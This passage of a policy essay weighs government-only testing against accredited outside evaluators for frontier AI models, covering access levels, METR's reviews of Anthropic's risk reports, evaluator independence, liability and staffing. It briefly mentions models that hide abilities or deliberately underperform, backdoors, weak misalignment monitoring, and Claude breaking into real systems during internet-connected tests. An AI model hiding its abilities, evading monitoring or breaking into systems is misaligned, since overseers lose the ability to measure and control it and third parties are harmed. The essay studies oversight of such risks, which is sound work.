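| EU code: submit results and sample transcripts | Only if the laboratory supplies them | Let the laboratory send them to the AI Office |
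| SB 53 and RAISE Act: publish a framework and follow it | Yes, after rewriting the framework | Little or none |

Companies could easily comply with the American state laws by stating in their frameworks that they rely on the federal laboratory. Under the European code, they could still review the scientific literature, interview experts and inspect their training data, but they could not do the model evaluations that the code also requires.

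If only the government could legally test models for dangerous capabilities, the code's exception for companies that can't find an outside evaluator would need to be removed. Otherwise, if the federal laboratory had a long queue, a company could advertise for 20 business days, find nobody legally able to help, and release a model that no one had tested for biological uplift.

The best reply from supporters of confinement is that the law can require companies to have their models tested by someone else, as company law already does for auditing accounts. European lawmakers could replace the AI Act's duty to "perform" an evaluation with a duty to ensure that an approved body performs it. The Act already lets the Commission appoint experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

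This reply is legally correct, and it also works fairly well in practice for the full assessment before release. If 15 companies each released two covered models a year, and each model needed 20 working days of biology testing, the testing would take 600 working days, or about a year's work for three teams.

But the code also requires lighter tests at set points during a model's development, and a new assessment before a materially changed version goes on sale. If only public institutions could do this testing, companies would again have to queue for government testers. A company would also need to see examples of dangerous answers to repair its classifiers, whereas it can usually correct its accounts without seeing the auditor's working papers.

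The laboratory would need duties of its own, including a deadline for each test and a rule for what happens if it misses that deadline. Otherwise it could delay a company's release indefinitely by not starting the test.

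## Accrediting outside evaluators

A rule allowing only accredited evaluators to elicit dangerous capabilities, like the one for select agents, would avoid the queue at a single public laboratory by spreading the work among several bodies. The accrediting authority would have to decide which tests private evaluators may run and how to stop the companies whose models they test from influencing them.

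### How other industries divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine systems for checking high-risk industries, eight American and one European. These include systems for certifying airliners, approving medical software, checking the cybersecurity of nuclear plants and auditing company accounts. Each check involves designing a test, collecting the evidence and judging it.

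Public bodies tend to do more of this work when the possible harm to outsiders is large, the risk is uncertain, a company's claims are expensive to verify and the information is sensitive. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three jobs. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the firms. Governments also do more when a few companies dominate the market, probably because they have fewer checks to make.

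From these cases the paper derives a three-step procedure:

1. Decide how critical the check is. A highly critical one needs an auditor independent of the company, either a public body or a private one that the state appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most efficiently. A large volume of routine checks favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that best fits both answers.

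Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in AI evaluations when testing for critical risks requires deep access to a model or sensitive information. Private firms under public oversight could check a company's management and security, and run standard question sets.

This is much weaker than a government-only rule. The paper accepts private experts for the most critical tests if the state appoints them, and suggests a testing team might even include senior staff from the AI company.

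It also estimates that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this work. Stein and colleagues took the number of government auditors in other industries and scaled it to an AI industry worth $25 billion. The estimate based on medical devices was 100 to 200 people, the one based on aviation was 600 to 900, and the one based on nuclear cybersecurity was 1,250 to 2,000. The nuclear estimate is scaled from only 40 employees, so a small error in that count would change it a lot. The $25 billion figure dates from 2024, and the same method would give a larger staff for a larger industry.

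The study describes what governments do but doesn't measure whether it keeps people safe. Aviation ranks near the top for public involvement, yet the American regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The designer of a test need not be the one who runs it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues discuss who should design tests. Their memo refers to nine criteria but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: the expertise it calls for, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent the test is, and how strongly the designer wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

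The memo considers first who could design a given test, then who should. It recommends that government write the test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may need secret information and nearly full access to the model. For an uplift study based on public information, it recommends funding several outside groups and perhaps requiring companies to develop tests too. It recommends the same for hacking tests that rely on prompts. So even for potentially catastrophic risks, two of its three examples leave much of the work outside government. The fifteen contributors include people from SecureBio and Apollo Research, which might receive such funding, but also one from AISI.

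### Standards that evaluators have set themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, has written AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside tests. SecureBio explains in its published principles how it applies AEF-1 and what it adds. It asks companies for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and says publicly if its access was too limited to judge a risk. A company sees the report before publication and may have confidential business information removed, but not bad results.

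SecureBio also guards against companies training their models on its tests. It keeps some tasks private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the others. A model that does much worse on the private tasks may have been trained on the others. Companies receive only summary scores, so they can't tune a model to particular questions.

Anthropic has set its own terms for outside evaluators. It announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and the design of its models.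 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

A third group works on making results comparable. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes the group, which NTI runs with Concordia AI and which includes participants from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. The group plans a common template for reporting biology tests, but will not run tests or certify anyone. Two testers can get different scores from the same model just because one set its reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max", and testers don't always report the setting.

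| | Independence | Payment | Security | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, following AEF-1 | No developer controls its research | Costs or nothing; never tied to results; always disclosed | Withholds hazardous details; keeps some tasks private | Its own reports, where disclosure is safe |
| Anthropic's terms for evaluators such as METR | No shares in the company | No financial dependence on the company | METR works on company equipment | METR publishes; Anthropic may redact within set categories |
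| NTI and Concordia AI's group | Members join by invitation; the list is secret | No stated terms | Members may discuss only public information | Voluntary guidance that attributes no remarks |

SecureBio's principles are the most complete of these, but they mainly cover what it publishes and shares, with little on how it protects its own computers. An accrediting authority would need to add a security standard and check that evaluators keep their promises.

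Governments have so far offered guidance. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links the AI institutes of nine countries and the EU, published advice for outside evaluators on automated tests. The AI companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when it is appropriate.

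California legislators considered going further with SB 813, which, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic, a variation on a proposal called the Frontier Act, would have overridden a good deal of state law.

### What testers can find at each level of access

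Even a skilled evaluator may miss a dangerous ability if the company limits their access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they think correspond to different standards in the European code of practice.

| Level | What testers can do | What they are likely to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "black-box" | Question the model, including versions without refusals or classifiers, and read its reasoning | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of its abilities |
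| 2, "grey-box" | Also retrain it on their own data, and see how likely it thought each possible next word was | Abilities that prompting misses, with more precise scores |
| 3, "white-box" | Also examine and alter its internal workings, and inspect the classifiers directly | Hidden behaviour, including deliberate underperformance |

At level 1, a low score is hard to interpret because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and may never find one that brings out the ability. They are also unlikely to find a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Retraining at level 2 gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve, as it did with gpt-oss. Level 3 should be the most informative, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model.

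Deeper access also gives an evaluator more to leak. The training data that brings out a harmful ability would be useful to an attacker, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry one company's secrets to another. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface. Charnock and colleagues think companies can already provide level 2 access with such precautions.

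The proposal allows evaluators at least 20 business days at the first two levels of access and more at the third. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is usually too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

### What METR could and could not establish about Anthropic

Much of an outside evaluator's work is judging evidence that a company has already collected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, assesses the risk of catastrophe from the company's models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They saw the full internal report but used no other evidence. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their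 review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

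A reader of the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring without any way of knowing it. That is a good reason to let an outsider see the private evidence. But the reviewers could not tell whether the internal report was complete. If Anthropic's staff had missed or omitted a bad test result, anyone who read only their report would probably not have found it. The public also has to trust METR about examples it can't see.

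In November, METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic supplied extensive internal data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so the greater access may not explain the more critical finding.

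Anthropic could still redact private information from the November review, but METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on anything removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment involving four companies, carries a similar statement. Readers can then learn whether the redacted information matters to the conclusion without seeing it. An accreditation rule could easily require such a statement from every evaluator.

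The rule should also require companies to register their thresholds with the authority before a test begins. An outside judgement means less if a company can change the standard after seeing the results. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its safety policy, though there may be good reasons for the update.

### What an accreditation rule would need

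The rule's scope should depend on what testers do to the model. Access levels are a poor guide, because a level 1 tester may have a version that never refuses and could get hazardous answers just by asking. A workable rule might require approval for testing frontier models without safeguards in biology, chemistry and hacking, and for any training of such a model to cause harm, but not for prompting a public model.

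Developers' own testing teams would need accreditation too, since they hold the same hazardous material. They could keep testing their models and fixing their classifiers, but an accredited outside evaluator would have to run or repeat the main tests before a release.

An entry test should measure whether applicants can elicit hidden skills. The authority could give them models trained to conceal a skill, like those in *The Elicitation Game*, along with some that lack the skill, to catch applicants who report skills that aren't there. Suppose the test included ten models with hidden skills and applicants had to find the skill in at least eight. A team that finds a hidden skill 90% of the time would pass about 93% of the time, while a team that finds one 60% of the time would pass about 17% of the time. The authority would need new models for each round, because applicants would talk to one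 another.

An evaluator can be skilled at elicitation and still have poor security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the same outside partner built all the tests in which Claude is known to have broken into real systems. The tests were mistakenly connected to the internet, which an inspector might have found quickly by trying to reach an outside website from within the test. A security standard should require evaluators to make that check before every run, keep logs where agents can't alter them, and have someone on duty who can stop the test. Evaluators that hold altered weights or hazardous transcripts would need stronger protection than those that work only on a developer's servers.

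Inspectors should arrive without notice and read a sample of transcripts. They should also repeat some of the tests, because an evaluator can follow every written procedure and still elicit capabilities badly.

The rule could set a deadline for finding incidents as well as for reporting them, by requiring evaluators to search the logs of every cyber test within 30 days. It should also cover near misses, and treat evaluators leniently if they promptly report their own honest mistakes, because otherwise they would have a reason not to search very hard.

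The authority should be able to suspend an evaluator immediately, reinstate it once it has fixed the problem, and permanently remove its accreditation if it conceals an incident. Suspension is a credible threat only if another evaluator can take over the work. If one organisation does all the accredited virology testing, the authority will hesitate to suspend it just before a major release. Each field therefore needs at least two accredited evaluators, one of which could be a public institute.

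Liability is harder to settle. If an evaluator's agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the victim may not know whether to sue the evaluator, the developer or both. Thurnherr and colleagues fear that uncertainty about liability may push small evaluators into exploitative contracts, and suggest that public bodies could take on the liability for a few years. This would help new evaluators enter the field but also give them less reason to be careful, so the cover should exclude harm that evaluators cause by ignoring the security standard.

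SB 813 would instead have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Developers would then have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. It would be safer to let courts treat an accredited test as evidence that the developer took care, but not as a complete defence.

### Can evaluators be independent of their clients?

Official approval doesn't stop an evaluator from pleasing its clients. The American government had formally recognised the main credit-rating agencies long before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created mortgage securities chose an agency and paid it for a rating, and many securities with top ratings then collapsed.

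Stein and colleagues cite a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-check part of their work. These auditors falsely passed far fewer factories, and the factories reduced their pollution.

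AI developers could similarly pay into a fund. The authority would choose evaluators by lot from those qualified and pay them a fixed fee from the fund. Stein and colleagues favour a mixture of public money and industry fees, and Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public body could negotiate access on an evaluator's behalf. SecureBio's ban on payment tied to results is useful but doesn't go as far, because a company that dislikes its results can still hire a different evaluator next time.

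Social ties can influence evaluators as well as money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to the company, it is too small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to stand aside.

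METR's published work is some evidence against the charge of capture. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning in October and November, and in May METR (2026) had found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But nobody can know what METR would have written if its staff had no friends at the company. Accreditation could address the complaint about authority by giving evaluators a legal right of access. It could also require staff to declare close relationships and not evaluate companies where they have them, although this may leave few evaluators in a small field.

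An authority would also have to decide whether a firm that profits from selling a model may judge its safety. Anthropic's evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, which formed a partnership with Anthropic in 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. A firm with such ties would have great difficulty qualifying under the rules for auditing accounts.

### Are there enough evaluators, and who would be left out?

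Stein and colleagues assume that testing a model for a single threat may take up to a dozen people. Suppose that five companies each release four major models a year, and that a team of 12 spends 20 working days testing each model for each of four threats. That comes to 19,200 person-days a year, or about 87 people working full time. This is feasible, since AISI alone had more technical staff than that in 2025. But releases come in clusters, and few people can do the most specialised work. For example, the six people METR has inside Anthropic can't also work at OpenAI in the same week.

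More access won't help if evaluators lack the right skills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests also matter. An authority that accredited too many weak evaluators to fill a shortage would make accreditation worthless. It could instead require outside evaluation first for the models and threats that matter most, and extend the requirement as more skilled evaluators became available.

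A broad rule would hurt academics and independent researchers most, because few could pay for the security or manage the paperwork. Under the narrower scope, they could still attack public models, collect rewards for the weaknesses they found, and study any open-weight model below the frontier. Stein and colleagues advise evaluators to develop methods on open models and transfer them to closed ones, so researchers without accreditation could still contribute a good deal. For work that did need accreditation, a public institute could run a secure facility where approved visitors from universities worked alongside its staff.

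Stein and colleagues suggest security clearances for anyone with grey-box or white-box access to highly capable models. In the United States, that would shut most foreign researchers out of such a facility. A background check like the one for people who handle select agents would exclude far fewer.
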